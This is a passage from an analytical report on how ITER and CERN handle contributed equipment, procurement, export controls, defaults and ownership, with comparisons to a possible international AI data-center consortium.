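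The host pays to install the connections, while the ITER Organization pays for many of the services it uses, such as rented offices, at "proven cost", meaning what they actually cost the host. A joint committee estimates each year's needs in advance. The members' agreed value for construction has no line for the land, the roads or the school, so Europe seems to earn no credit for them. Europe benefits instead from having the project in its territory, which brings jobs and local contracts.

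Buildings follow different rules because they count as an in-kind contribution. Europe's two main building packages total 392.3 kIUA, or about €817 million at the 2024 rate. Nearly every other in-kind item can be made on another continent, but buildings have to go up where the machine is, so it was natural to assign them to the host.

The ITER Organization must obey French rules on nuclear safety, radiation, health and the environment, and the Council cannot decide on these matters without Euratom's agreement. In return, Euratom must cover any material increase in construction costs caused by significant changes in French regulation after the first license application, unless the changes come from international standards that do not stem solely from the host's own rules. France will take over the machine for dismantling, along with a fund that all the members have paid into, and will pay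 any extra costs caused by new French rules on decommissioning or waste.

The principle is sensible because, without it, a host would have no financial reason to avoid regulations that raise everyone's costs. But it could be difficult to apply. For example, one could about equally reasonably describe the tighter safety requirements that followed the Fukushima accident as French or as international.

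A state that hosted a joint AI data center would have comparable powers over electricity prices, planning permission, data protection and the export of the chips. It would also be the hardest member to replace. ITER's treaty accordingly denies Euratom, the host, the right to withdraw that the other six members have.

### The test facility in Padua

Some of what members provide for ITER stays outside France, including the Neutral Beam Test Facility in Padua, Italy. A neutral beam injector heats the gas inside a fusion machine by firing very fast atoms into it. Only charged particles can be accelerated, but the machine's magnets would deflect them, so the injector accelerates ions and neutralizes them before they enter. ITER's injectors need about a million volts and have to run for up to an hour, which no earlier injector had done. The project wanted to test the design before installing it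 in a radioactive machine where repairs would be slow.

Europe and Japan do most of the work on ITER's injectors. In the 2006 allocation, the heating injectors were worth 97.7 kIUA, of which Europe took about 46 and Japan about 51. Most of Japan's part was the high-voltage power supply. India took a smaller injector for measurements, worth 21.1 kIUA. The same three members supplied equipment to the test facility in Padua, which is hosted by Consorzio RFX, a consortium of Italian research institutions. Italy provided the buildings and much of the workforce. The facility has two test machines. SPIDER tests the ion source, and MITICA is a full-scale prototype of a heating injector.

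SPIDER began operating in 2018. Its early runs revealed unwanted electrical discharges around the back of the ion source, the kind of fault the facility was meant to find, and the team shut the machine down in late 2021 for a long overhaul. A national institute runs SPIDER in its own buildings with equipment from several members, which shows that a joint project can get useful work from a site it does not control.

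Italy's injector test facility is the closest thing in ITER to a national data center that serves an AI consortium. Italy keeps the site and the trained staff, and the other members get results without building a second facility. This also avoids shipping a large, delicate installation to France for a job that will end once the injectors work.

But the project's dependence on Padua is limited, because ITER needs only test results from the facility. If Italy closed it, the project would lose time and take more risk with its injectors, but it could still build them using what it had already learned. An AI consortium that trained its models in a member's data center would need the machines every day, so that member's government could stop the work within minutes by cutting off access.

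## How an ITER component is ordered, checked and delivered

A Procurement Arrangement is the agreement between the ITER Organization and a Domestic Agency for one package of equipment. The agency promises goods that meet a specification, and the ITER Organization promises credit in return. The two sides have signed about 140 arrangements, according to the ITER Organization's *Manufacturing*. The agencies have awarded more than 3,300 contracts for design or fabrication, or about 24 per arrangement.

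Arrangement 5.5.P4.US.01, which covers some of the American diagnostics, is a fairly ordinary example. The ITER Organization approved its text in November 2012. Minihane (2012), in *Procurement Arrangement 5.5.P4.US.01*, set out the main terms in 13 pages, and Minihane (2012), in *5.5.P4.US.01 Annex A*, added the management rules. Each of the three items also has its own technical annex:

- a laser instrument that measures the density of the hot gas (1.72304 kIUA)
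- a receiver for the microwaves that electrons in the gas give off, which reveal its temperature (1.4432 kIUA)
- a port plug, the structure that fills one of the openings in the vacuum vessel and holds the instruments (1.28915 kIUA)

Together they make up the 4.45539 kIUA package worth about €9.3 million at the 2024 rate.

Other arrangements may differ, though much of the wording is probably standard. The abstract of Annex A names an instrument that isn't in the package, presumably left over from an earlier document. The 2012 credit values may also be out of date. By 2020 the ITER Organization was adjusting them every year for refinements to the arrangements and for extra investments linked to design changes, according to its *Domestic Agency Procurement Highlights*.

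### The specification

For the microwave receiver, the ITER Organization specified what the system had to do and left most of the design to the United States. *Annex B for the supply of Electron Cyclotron Emission (ECE) Diagnostic Front* (Udintsev, 2012) describes the requirements in 78 pages. The ITER Organization had already produced a conceptual design, and reviewers had written 45 comments on it. The United States then took responsibility for the preliminary and final designs and for proving that the finished system worked. Its engineers could propose a different solution if it met the requirements and the ITER Organization agreed.

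This gives the member some freedom but also most of the risk, because its credit stays the same even if the design is harder than expected.

The specification also has to account for other members' work. India supplies part of the same microwave diagnostic, so the American software must work with the Indian software. Europe provides a camera system that goes into the American port plug. The ITER Organization supplies windows, cables and control software, and manages disputes over which party is responsible for what.

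A joint AI project could specify performance in the same way, such as a required amount of computing power and memory, or it could name a particular chip. A performance specification would let members use different suppliers, but the project would have to make their machines work together.

### Choosing a supplier

The American agency, US ITER, runs the tender under US procurement rules. At least 20 working days before it approaches suppliers, it must send the ITER Organization a description of the tender. The description covers the type of procedure, the schedule, the intellectual property terms and the criteria for judging whether a company has enough skill and experience. The ITER Organization has 15 calendar days to approve or reject it. If the ITER Organization does not answer in that time, US ITER can go ahead.

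The ITER Organization can also send a representative to the agency's evaluation team to advise on the technical side of the bids. The adviser signs a confidentiality certificate. In keeping with the system of fixed values, the adviser does not need to assess the finances unless someone doubts that the company is financially sound.

The ITER Organization does more than advise. Some of the equipment in this package matters for nuclear safety, so the agency needs the ITER Organization's agreement before it awards contracts. It also needs agreement for any subcontractor that a supplier did not name in its original bid. But if the ITER Organization does not object in writing within seven working days, the agency may proceed.

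The negotiators of 2006 had also provided for tighter control in some cases. A Domestic Agency could hand all technical supervision of a contract to the ITER Organization and act only as the funding and contracting body. In exceptional cases the ITER Organization could sign the contract itself, and the member would pay for the equipment and for administering the contract. The member could still direct the work to its own industry, because its agency could run the call for tenders.

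### Hold points

No supplier may start work until the ITER Organization has accepted its quality plan. Before manufacturing begins, the supplier also needs an accepted manufacturing and inspection plan, which lists the production steps and the checks on each. The agency and the ITER Organization mark the steps they want to attend or approve.

Udintsev defined several kinds of control point, which differ mainly in whether the supplier has to wait:

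- **Notification point:** The supplier announces a step at least 14 days in advance and carries on even if nobody replies.
- **Authorization-to-proceed point:** The supplier waits for the agency, which has four days to review the test data. The ITER Organization then has three days to react to the agency's decision.
- **Hold point:** The supplier stops the work concerned until it receives clearance. The agency has up to seven days to review the data, and the ITER Organization has up to seven more to confirm or reject the agency's assessment.

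The microwave receiver has 12 hold points, including the preliminary and final designs, the prototype tests, readiness for manufacture, the factory tests and final acceptance at the ITER site. If either reviewer finds a problem, the supplier and the agency may have to draw up a recovery plan before work resumes.

Several of these checks come before production, when engineers can still fix a mistake by changing the drawings. They are worth the delay for a one-off instrument that has to work for years in a radioactive machine. A state contributing thousands of identical commercial chips would probably need far fewer checks, because the manufacturer would already have finished the design and sold the same chips to others.

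### Inspections

The ITER Organization has no contract with the American factories, so it depends on the agency for access to them. In its contracts, the agency must secure access rights for itself, the ITER Organization and, where necessary, the French nuclear safety authorities. The agency also coordinates all contact between the ITER Organization and the suppliers. Representatives of the ITER Organization must normally have an escort from the agency and accept confidentiality obligations.

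The agency sends a progress report every month and must report anything that could delay the work as soon as possible. If the ITER Organization is still worried about quality, it can ask for an unscheduled inspection, but it must describe its concerns and give its reasons. The agency then assesses the effect on cost and schedule, and the two sides agree on what to do and when before the inspection takes place.

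The French authorities have somewhat stronger rights over equipment that matters for safety, including the right to unscheduled inspections, but the ITER Organization must still coordinate their access with the agency in advance.

The ITER Organization can also monitor production through a Field Team that it sets up and runs in the country where the work is taking place. Article 13 of the ITER Agreement obliges each member to host such a team if the project needs one. The team would still need permission to enter a supplier's premises.

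### Factory tests, shipping and acceptance

The agency has to show that the microwave receiver meets the measurement requirements under simulated ITER conditions, including vibration and noise, before shipping it. It also tests the software with a small version of ITER's control system, which the ITER Organization provides. The ITER Organization approves the test plan beforehand and may watch the tests. The agency then submits the results and waits for approval to ship.

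Some components go first to an American facility that fits them into the port plug. The assembled plug goes through further tests before it leaves for France. The agency packs the parts in wooden boxes with accelerometers that can record a drop.

The agency bears the risk of loss or damage until it delivers the equipment to the ITER site. Minihane encouraged but did not require the agency to take out transport insurance. The agency handles export formalities and the ITER Organization handles import formalities. Europe, as Host Party, covers the last part of the journey.

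If the site isn't ready, the ITER Organization can ask to postpone delivery, with at least 60 days' notice before the delivery date. The agency must then store and maintain the equipment free of charge for 60 days. After that, the two sides are supposed to agree on reimbursing the agency's documented costs. Without such a rule, a member that finished on time could have to pay for a delay elsewhere in the project.

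When the equipment arrives, the ITER Organization inspects it for transport damage and carries out preliminary acceptance, when ownership passes. It then installs the equipment with help from American experts. Final acceptance requires proof of performance, compliance with the approved design, correction of any defects and complete documentation of what the supplier built. After preliminary acceptance, the agency keeps a limited duty to repair defects.

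US ITER also provides technical help during installation, trains operators and commissions the equipment. For each of the two instruments, this includes up to three person-years of work after the machine starts producing plasma, at no extra cost to the ITER Organization.

### How a milestone becomes credit

The agency earns credit in stages. Each of the three items has a schedule that assigns part of its value to particular milestones and deliveries. If the schedule for the microwave receiver assigned 10 percent of its value to approval of the final design, the United States would receive 0.14432 kIUA of credit at that point, or about €300,000 at the 2024 rate.

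To claim credit for a milestone, the agency files a request form with evidence that it has reached the milestone. The ITER Organization has 45 calendar days to approve or reject the claim, and if it doesn't respond, the claim is approved. It must explain any rejection, and the agency then has 30 days to submit a recovery plan agreed with the ITER Organization. The process repeats until the ITER Organization approves the claim. The last credit note completes the arrangement.

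Several other deadlines work in the same way, but hold points during production do not.

| Decision | Time for the ITER Organization to respond | If it does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the tender | 15 calendar days | The agency may proceed |
| Supplier criteria and intellectual property terms | 10 working days | The agency may proceed |
| Proposed supplier or new subcontractor | 7 working days | The agency may award the contract |
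| Authorization-to-proceed point | 3 calendar days | The agency's decision stands |
| Hold point during production | 7 calendar days | The supplier still needs clearance |
| Request for credit | 45 calendar days | The agency receives the credit |

These rules protect the agencies from delays at the central office, a reasonable concern when one organization has to supervise some 140 arrangements. However, an overworked official could let a weak claim through by missing the deadline. That would put a wrong entry in the accounts, but it would not release a component from a hold point or count as final acceptance.

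Credit can accumulate slowly. Twelve years after the ITER Organization approved this arrangement, the United States had earned only 5.5 percent of the credit for its diagnostics. Its contractors did not have to wait for it, because the agency pays them from American funds under separate contracts.

### Export controls

Under the Procurement Arrangement, the agency must obtain any export license it needs. But Article 20(5) of the ITER treaty, which takes precedence over the arrangement, excuses members from transfers that would break their own export laws. If the American government refused a license, the ITER Organization could not use the arrangement to demand the equipment.

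The ITER Organization might still be able to demand money. Article 20(5) excuses a member from transferring equipment or technology, but does not mention its duty to contribute its share of the project's cost. An agency can be made to pay for a replacement if it is unable to fulfil its arrangement, which would arguably be the case here. Neither text settles whether the agency would have to pay. States pooling chips, which are subject to much stricter export controls than most scientific equipment, would be wise to settle this in advance.

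Export controls affect inspections as well as deliveries, because showing a foreign engineer how something works can count as exporting technology. Minihane warned that visitors from certain countries or organizations might need an American license to enter a factory. If the United States controls the technology more tightly, for example for national security, any foreign visitor might need one. The warning applies to staff of the ITER Organization, to other Domestic Agencies and to the French safety authorities.

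Visitors in the restricted categories, and those from "sensitive countries", must give at least 60 to 90 days' notice, and a visa may take longer. But a supplier may give only 14 days' notice of a manufacturing step, so an inspector who needed a license could easily miss it, and the ITER Organization would have to send someone of another nationality. The annex partly solves this with a one-time clearance that lets a small group enter freely for a set period.

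A license can also cover the whole project. *Technical Specification for ECH TL Gyrotron Conditioning RF Load*, a 2020 US ITER document about a device for ITER's microwave heating system, carries an export-control warning. Under a named license, the ITER Organization may distribute the document among the member nations for peaceful fusion research. This suggests that export control need not require a separate application for every document and member. But such a license depends on the government that issued it, and ITER's members include China and Russia.

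Other members have similar laws. Fusion for Energy's *model direct supply contract* uses the EU's 2021 export regulation to define dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Article 20 of the treaty requires ITER's Council to set a common policy on peaceful use and non-proliferation, and a working group was to recommend rules on transfers. Adopting the policy requires unanimity, so any member can block a rule.

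### When a member fails to deliver

If the agency cannot fulfil the arrangement, it first tries to agree on a recovery plan with the ITER Organization. If they cannot agree, the ITER Organization can terminate all or part of the arrangement by written notice and buy the equipment itself. The agency must pay for the purchase and the administrative cost of taking it over.

Within 60 days of the notice, the agency pays an agreed share of the arrangement's remaining value. The ITER Organization then sends a quarterly statement of its actual costs, and whichever side owes money has 60 days to pay.

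Suppose the United States had earned 1 kIUA of credit on the diagnostics before the arrangement collapsed. The remaining 3.45539 kIUA would be worth about €7.2 million at the 2024 rate. If the two sides agreed on a first payment of half that amount, the agency would owe €3.6 million within 60 days. If the replacement and its administration eventually cost €12 million, the agency would owe another €8.4 million.

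This rule is demanding because the arrangement does not cap the final cost. It gives the agency a good reason to accept a recovery plan, since the agency controls the spending as long as it keeps the work.

Late delivery has milder consequences. The main text sets no penalty for each day or month of delay, and the two sides can revise the delivery dates when the project's overall schedule changes. An agency could therefore be years behind the original date without being in breach. The duty to pay covers the cost of a replacement but not the losses of other members whose equipment is held up by the delay.

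### How strong the remedy is against a government

The ITER Organization needs the failing member's cooperation at nearly every stage. The parties must agree on the size of the first payment and on a scheme for settling later costs, which they would negotiate only after termination. The arrangement also refers to an agency that is "unable" to fulfil its obligations, so a government that was able to deliver but chose not to could dispute whether the clause applied. The ITER Organization would surely argue that it did.

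If an American package were terminated, the money could be even harder to obtain. Congress likes to fund equipment, but it would instead have to make a cash payment of the kind it has refused before, and it would probably have to pay more.

If the United States disputed the bill, the arrangement would require both sides to follow Article 25 of the treaty. They would first consult each other. Either could then ask the chair of the Council to mediate. If the chair came from a party to the dispute, another member's representative would mediate instead. The mediation meeting has to begin within 30 days of the request and end within another 60, after which the mediator recommends a solution. Neither side has to accept it, and arbitration or any other binding procedure requires both to agree.

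The ITER Organization would also find it difficult to sue a member in a national court. The treaty gives it the legal capacity to bring proceedings, but Article 15 preserves whatever immunity the members have in their own territory and in other states.

The ITER Organization can withhold credit without anyone's consent. This would leave a visible gap in the member's account, but it would not affect the member's votes, which follow the agreed cost shares, or directly hurt the suppliers, since the agency pays them. The member would mostly face political pressure from the other members, which may be considerable because they all need each other to deliver.

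The duty to pay is therefore likely to work best when a supplier fails for commercial reasons. If an American supplier went bankrupt, the United States would have a clear obligation, a known way to meet it and no particular reason to resist. The duty is a much weaker remedy when a government has lost interest in the project or quarreled with the other members, because that government has to authorize the payment.

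Even with prompt payment, the ITER Organization might not get the equipment. It would need to find another qualified company, give it a usable design and wait for it to build the component. A consortium that received cash instead of promised chips might also have to wait if manufacturers had already sold the next year's output.

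## Who owns contributed equipment at ITER and at CERN

When the United States delivers an instrument to ITER, the ITER Organization becomes its owner. At CERN, an American university that supplies part of a detector normally keeps ownership of it, even after it is installed. For parts of its accelerators, however, CERN seems to want ownership itself, as ITER does.

### How title passes at ITER

The ITER treaty lets the ITER Organization own property but restricts what it can do with it. Under Article 8(3), in the text published in the Official Journal of the European Union, the organization may use its resources, which include contributed components, only for the project. It could not give a Japanese magnet to an unrelated laboratory, for example, though it could probably sell a surplus one and spend the money on the machine. The Council must agree unanimously before the organization can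 offer property as security for a loan. The organization's property has whatever legal immunity the organization needs in the members' territories to do its work.

Article 20 also requires the organization and the members to use anything they receive under the treaty only for peaceful purposes. They may not pass it to anyone else for making nuclear weapons or for any other non-peaceful use.

The treaty leaves the timing of ownership transfer to other documents. In the 2012 arrangement for the American diagnostics, Minihane tied it to delivery at the ITER site and preliminary acceptance, and the risk of loss transfers at the same time. The American agency would therefore bear the loss if the microwave receiver were damaged on the way to the site, but if a crane dropped it a month after acceptance, the loss would fall on the ITER Organization, and so on all the members that fund it.

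After that, the agency must still repair or replace, free of charge, anything that proves defective before the machine produces its first plasma or within two years, whichever comes first. The ITER Organization has to provide reasonable evidence that the fault came from manufacturing and not from storage, assembly or installation.

This protection may be limited, because ITER components may not be switched on for a long time. If the two years run from preliminary acceptance, as the wording suggests, the duty to repair an instrument accepted in 2027 would end in 2029, a decade before the machine is due to reach full operation. The ITER Organization would then be responsible for any hidden fault that appeared only in use. Under the arrangement, each side also bears most of its own losses, except in cases of gross negligence or intentional misconduct.

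### Leaving ITER and closing it down

A member that leaves ITER apparently gets back neither the components it contributed nor their value, because Article 26, which governs withdrawal, has no provision for returning or refunding them. The departing member still owes its full contribution to construction.

If a member with the standard share of 325.245 kIUA had earned 200 kIUA of credit when it gave notice of withdrawal, it would still owe 125.245 kIUA, or about €261 million at the 2024 rate. The treaty does not specify whether the member would have to finish its components or could pay cash instead, and leaves the ITER Organization to document the details "in consultation with the withdrawing Party".

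Withdrawal is also slow, taking effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which the member gives notice. A member that gave notice in early 2027 would leave at the end of 2028. Rights and obligations from before the withdrawal continue, so the member presumably keeps any licenses it already has to other members' inventions.

A member that withdraws during operation rather than construction must also pay its agreed share of decommissioning costs, which is 10 or 13 percent for every member allowed to leave. This gives a member with doubts a reason to withdraw before the machine starts.

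The ITER treaty has no clause for expelling a member, so a member leaves only if it chooses to or if all seven agree to end the project. Before ending it, they would have to allow time to deactivate the machine and secure the money for decommissioning.

Before France takes over the machine and the decommissioning fund at the end of the project, the ITER Organization must bring the facilities to a condition it has agreed with the French government. Once France accepts the handover, the organization is no longer responsible for the facilities unless the two have agreed otherwise. France must follow the rules on peaceful use and report regularly on the dismantling to the members that paid into the fund.

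ITER's members do not get their components back when the project ends, and they would have little reason to want them. By then, a Korean or Indian component from inside the machine will be radioactive waste, and its owner will have to pay to dispose of it. The members therefore gave up title to equipment that was always going to become a liability. A data center would be different because the land, the power connection and perhaps some of the chips could still be valuable when the project ended, and under a rule like ITER's the host would get all of them.

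### Accelerator parts at CERN

CERN buys most of its accelerator equipment with its members' dues but has also accepted parts from outside. Non-member states usually contribute under a cooperation agreement, which sets the general legal framework, and CERN then signs protocols and addenda with them for particular projects.

The most important early example is the American contribution to the Large Hadron Collider. American physicists had long worked on detectors at foreign laboratories, but Fermilab (1997), an American accelerator laboratory, described this as the first significant American contribution to building an accelerator abroad. AIP's *U.S. and CERN Sign LHC Agreement* (1997) pointed out that the agreement came about four years after Congress canceled the Superconducting Super Collider, a larger machine planned for the United States. American physicists who wanted to work at the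 highest energies now had to do so in Geneva.

CERN (1997) announced the total as $531 million. Patwa (2024), in *Overview of Cooperation Agreements between CERN and the United States*, broke it down into three ceilings:

- up to $200 million from the Department of Energy for the accelerator
- up to $250 million from the same department for the ATLAS and CMS detectors
- up to $81 million from the National Science Foundation for the same two detectors

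About 62 percent of the money was for the experiments. The agreement initially ran for 20 years and now renews annually unless a party gives notice.

The United States promised specific items for the accelerator by set dates. A schedule in CERN and the U.S. Department of Energy's *Implementing Arrangement to the Accelerator Protocol* (2002), revised in October 2002, lists sets of magnets by their position in the ring, with the first set due on December 19, 2003, and the last on August 31, 2005.

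The two sides have used the same approach for the High-Luminosity LHC, an upgrade that will produce many more collisions. Patwa put the American in-kind contribution to the upgraded accelerator at up to $275 million, and the Department of Energy's contribution to the two detectors at up to $410 million. The United States was to supply 16 beam-focusing magnets, according to Hesla's *HL-LHC Accelerator Upgrade Project Receives Approval to Move Full-speed-ahead*. Williams's *The Final Magnet for the High-Luminosity Upgrade of the Large Hadron Collider* reports that the last of 21 has left Berkeley Lab in California for testing before shipment. The extra five are presumably spares or replacements.

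CERN is itself contributing two large underground cryostats, which are vessels for very cold liquids, to a neutrino experiment in the United States.

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Co-operation Agreement concerning Scientific and Technical Co-operation in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (2015) is the framework agreement. It allocates rights to inventions in some detail but does not assign title to equipment. Each project has its own protocol, which is supposed to cover the transfer and use of materials.

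The framework is also a fairly weak commitment. All cooperation depends on the availability of funds, so Congress could stop paying without putting the United States in breach. Except for disputes about inventions, the parties must settle disagreements about the agreement by talking to each other and may not take them to any court or tribunal. If the United States or CERN ended the agreement, its terms would still apply to work already done.

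CERN set out its approach to ownership more explicitly in a draft agreement with British universities, *Addendum No. 4 KExxx to Framework Collaboration Agreement KNxxx* (2020). The draft is unsigned and still contains gaps and drafters' questions, so it is evidence of what CERN wanted at the time, and the final terms may differ. Under the draft, the University of Southampton would build nine devices that connect superconducting power cables to magnets in the upgraded collider.

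The university would ship each device, insured, at its own cost. CERN would test the device and, if it passed, grant final acceptance within six months of delivery. The device would then become CERN's property. For another two years, the university would have to repair hidden defects, but only those caused by a failure to follow the agreed quality procedures.

Under these terms CERN would take title later than the ITER Organization does. A device could spend months in tests at CERN while the university still owned it. This protects CERN from taking ownership of a device that does not work. One drafter asked whether to add a provisional acceptance within a month of arrival, which would have brought the procedure closer to ITER's.

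In the draft, CERN covers part of Southampton's contribution by paying £825,000 in cash, supplying materials and tooling worth £1.35 million, and lending staff time worth £270,000, about £2.4 million altogether. Other members' institutes may have had similar deals, because CERN lists "in-kind contributions" from member and associate states separately from "full in-kind contributions". The list of full contributions includes the American laboratories, Japan's KEK and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. If the labels mean what they seem to, CERN helps states that already pay dues with the cost of their equipment, while non-members pay for the whole item.

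CERN probably owns the American magnets, since it insisted on owning the nine connection boxes beside them. The draft with Southampton does not prove this, because the magnets come under different protocols, which could set different ownership terms.

### Detector parts at CERN

Each CERN experiment has its own memorandum of understanding, which contains the promises of equipment and money for that experiment. The General Conditions apply to all approved experiments on the CERN site. Under the version dated February 20, 2008, the General Conditions are legally binding but the memorandum is not (CERN 2008).

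An institute's promise to build part of a detector therefore rests on good faith, but the rules about who owns that part afterwards are legally binding on the parties. This arrangement suits them because a university physics department often cannot guarantee that its government will keep funding it for ten years, and a binding promise to build might keep it from joining at all. The parties still need definite rules about who owns a two-ton piece of steel and who has to take it away.

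#### The memorandum of understanding

CERN and the institutes are the parties to the memorandum, and funding agencies may sign on the institutes' behalf. The General Conditions list what it should normally contain:

- the institutes and funding agencies taking part, and the people with particular responsibilities
- who will build and install each piece of equipment, with a timetable
- what the equipment will cost and how much each party will contribute
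- who will maintain and operate it

The memorandum must also state that the General Conditions apply, and any special agreements are attached as appendices. A Collaboration may put construction and operation in separate documents. CMS did so in CERN's *MoU for M&O* (2002), which sets out how the participants calculate, review and share the cost of maintaining and operating the detector. It leaves computing to a further memorandum.

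The Collaboration's management administers the common funds that pay for shared items, and the institutes are collectively responsible for maintaining and operating the equipment. Under the General Conditions, for example, an Italian institute that owns a set of detector chambers does not have to keep them running alone, and a French institute cannot refuse to help just because the chambers are Italian.

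Expensive experiments at CERN have a Resources Review Board, which includes one representative from each funding agency and the managements of CERN and the Collaboration. CERN's director of research chairs it. The board agrees the memorandum, approves annual budgets, monitors the common funds and checks whether equipment is arriving on schedule. If an institute is seriously late, the Collaboration's spokesperson must tell the director of research promptly.

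The board cannot fine anyone. The Collaboration first tries to resolve a broken promise in consultation with CERN, and the board takes it up if that fails. The board has influence because its members control the money and each wants the others to pay.

#### Ownership, removal and disposal

Delivering equipment to CERN does not change who owns it unless the owner and CERN agree otherwise in writing. Even when CERN's purchasing office buys something on an institute's behalf, title passes immediately to the institute. Several institutes, or the whole Collaboration, can own an item jointly.

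The Collaboration must keep an inventory showing who owns each item, and CERN's insurance covers only the items listed. CERN pays for this insurance, which covers fire, explosion, natural disaster and water damage. It does not cover accidents during transport or lifting, though CERN may arrange that cover at the institute's expense. The Collaboration bears any loss the policy does not pay for, and the parties are generally not liable to each other for damage.

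The most important limit on an owner's rights is Article 6.12, which requires an institute to keep the equipment it provides available to the Collaboration until CERN's director of research, with the spokesperson's agreement, declares the experiment completed. For an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, that can take decades. The Collaboration can ask an institute to remove unneeded equipment, but the institute has no right to take back anything the Collaboration still wants.

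An institute's title therefore gives it very little control while the experiment is running. It cannot sell the equipment to a buyer who would remove it, or move it to another laboratory. Its title matters mainly at the end of the experiment, when it must remove the equipment within six months of a request from CERN. The Collaboration pays for dismantling and removal, including disposal of any radioactive waste, unless it and CERN have agreed otherwise. The removal must also comply with the laws of every country the equipment passes through.

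An owner that doesn't want its equipment back can agree to transfer it to CERN or let a later experiment use it. NA49, which studied collisions between heavy nuclei, stopped taking data in 2002, and a new Collaboration, NA61, took over most of its detector, including the large gas-filled chambers that track particles. The General Conditions of 2008 have no special procedure for such a handover. The owners would have to give their equipment to the new group or to CERN, or keep title and lend it, and the new group would need to know which in order to list the items for insurance. Reuse saves a great deal of money, but someone has to find every owner first, and by then some of the institutes may have lost interest or closed the group that built the part.

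If the two sides cannot settle a dispute about any of this amicably, either can refer it to the president of the CERN Council, whose decision is final. ITER's treaty gives nobody a comparable power.

### Inventions

A project that owns a machine may still need permission to repair or copy it, because the inventions in it can belong to someone else. ITER's *Intellectual property* divides intellectual property into background, which existed before the treaty or falls outside its scope, and generated, which comes from work on the project. The members and the ITER Organization must share both kinds under certain conditions, through licenses or commercial arrangements. The terms depend on whether the user wants the invention for publicly funded fusion research, commercial fusion or something unrelated to fusion.

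The American arrangement also requires the agency, before awarding a contract, to tell the ITER Organization what background intellectual property the supplier intends to build into the hardware. If the supplier later claims additional background property, the agency must prove that the property exists and explain why nobody mentioned it earlier. Without this rule, the ITER Organization could find out years after delivery that it needed a company's permission to replace a circuit board.

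Under the General Conditions at CERN, an institute that brings proprietary information into an experiment keeps ownership of it, but the other institutes get a free, irrevocable license to use it for that experiment. CERN and any of the institutes can use the resulting data for their own non-military science. The Southampton draft is broader and would give CERN a perpetual license to repair, reproduce, modify and replace the devices for its scientific program, or to have another company do so.

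Under CERN's 2015 agreement with the United States, an invention generally belongs to the side that employs or sponsors the inventor, and to both sides if their inventors made it together. Unless a protocol provides otherwise, the American agencies may exploit or license inventions from the joint work in the United States, and CERN may do so in its member and associate states. The parties have to agree on rights everywhere else.

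### Russia's departure from CERN

Russia's exit tested CERN's rules on a participant that had supplied equipment for decades but had never been a Member State. According to CERN's *Russian Federation*, Russia contributed to the Large Hadron Collider itself under a 1996 protocol and a 2002 extension, and in 2006 signed the memoranda on maintaining and operating the four large experiments. Russia supplied parts for a CMS calorimeter, which measures the energy of particles. Workers had machined these parts from more than a million brass shell casings left over from the Soviet Navy's wartime stocks.

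In December 2023 the CERN Council decided that the cooperation agreement with Russia, its protocols and the experiment memoranda would end on November 30, 2024. The five-year agreement had entered into force on December 1, 2019, so CERN did not have to cut the main agreement short. The resolution applied to institutions and did not affect Russian nationals working for institutes elsewhere, as World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* reported.

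CERN and its partners had to replace the contributions Russia had promised. Joachim Mnich, CERN's director for research and computing, put these at 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for maintaining and operating the experiments, plus 50 million francs of in-kind contributions to upgrades, spread over several years (Physics Today, *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine*, 2024). A CERN spokesman put them at 2.7 million francs a year, or about 4.5 percent of the running costs of the collider's experiments, plus at least 40 million francs by 2028 (heise online, *CERN*). The annual figures may differ because of a currency mix-up, since Physics Today converted 2.3 million francs to $2.7 million. Nothing in either account suggests that Russia paid a penalty or covered the cost of replacing its contributions.

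About 1,000 scientists from a few dozen institutes in Russia had worked at CERN before the invasion of Ukraine. Teams had more than two years to prepare for their departure, and ATLAS moved tasks and know-how to its other institutes. About 90 people found posts in Europe or the United States and could stay, partly because CERN gave priority to scientists essential to running the machines. Mnich felt the handover had worked in most cases, though he allowed that some science might suffer. He was defending his own organization's decision, but the experiments also had an interest in making the handover work.

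The break was also incomplete, because CERN kept its separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international organization near Moscow to which several hundred of the 1,000 scientists belonged. CERN would not, however, start new joint projects under that agreement.

The losses that CERN reported were parts that Russia had not yet delivered. Neither CERN's account nor Physics Today's covers who now owns the parts already in the detectors. The General Conditions have no rule that ends an institute's ownership when it leaves. A Russian institute could in principle still own brass in the CMS detector, unless the owners had agreed otherwise in writing, even though its staff can no longer take part in the experiment.

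If Russian institutes still own the brass, that would make little difference while CMS is running, because the brass is in CERN's cavern and nobody can remove it without taking the detector apart. It could become a problem later, because owners must remove their own equipment and CERN has ended its relations with these institutes. Export rules and sanctions might also prevent anyone from shipping the parts to Russia, so CERN might have to dispose of the institutes' property itself.

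The end of the memoranda creates another difficulty, because the General Conditions apply to an experiment partly through its memorandum. A Russian institute could argue that CERN had canceled the agreement, and with it the institute's duty to leave its equipment in place. CERN would have a good answer, since the General Conditions are supposed to remain in force after a memorandum expires. But the drafters were evidently thinking of experiments that had finished, and a lawyer could argue that the provision doesn't cover one that is still running.

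If Russia ever left ITER, the ITER Organization would at least own every Russian component that it had accepted.

### The rules side by side

| | ITER | CERN accelerators (2020 draft) | CERN experiments (2008 rules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Passes to the ITER Organization on delivery, after preliminary acceptance | Passes to CERN on final acceptance | Stays with the institute, unless it agrees otherwise with CERN |
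| Risk of loss | Moves to the ITER Organization together with title | University insures the shipment; the draft does not divide the risk on site | Falls on the Collaboration, except that CERN insures listed items against fire, explosion, natural disaster and water |
| Repair | Agency fixes manufacturing defects until first plasma or for two years, whichever is shorter | University fixes hidden defects from breaches of quality procedures for two years | Institutes maintain the equipment collectively |
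| Removal | France takes over the facilities and the decommissioning fund | No separate rule; CERN is the owner | Owner removes it within six months of a request, and the Collaboration pays |
| Exit | Possible after ten years, except for Euratom; construction contribution remains due | Either side may terminate for a substantial breach that the other has not corrected within two months | No exit payment; equipment must stay until the experiment ends |

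The ITER column combines the treaty with one American arrangement, and other arrangements may set different periods for repair.

### What each rule buys

The ITER Organization takes title to contributed components, so it can cut, weld, move or replace them without asking the country that made them. A new government in that country cannot demand a component back, and neither can a creditor of the company that built it. Single ownership is also convenient because the ITER Organization must obtain French licenses for the whole nuclear machine and answer for its safety.

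Members that transfer ownership of their equipment to the project give it up for good, so a member that later regrets joining has nothing to recover. Each member also has to persuade its finance ministry to spend a large sum on an asset that will belong to someone else. As owner, the project is exposed to costs that the members would otherwise have borne, including those from most faults that appear after the repair period.

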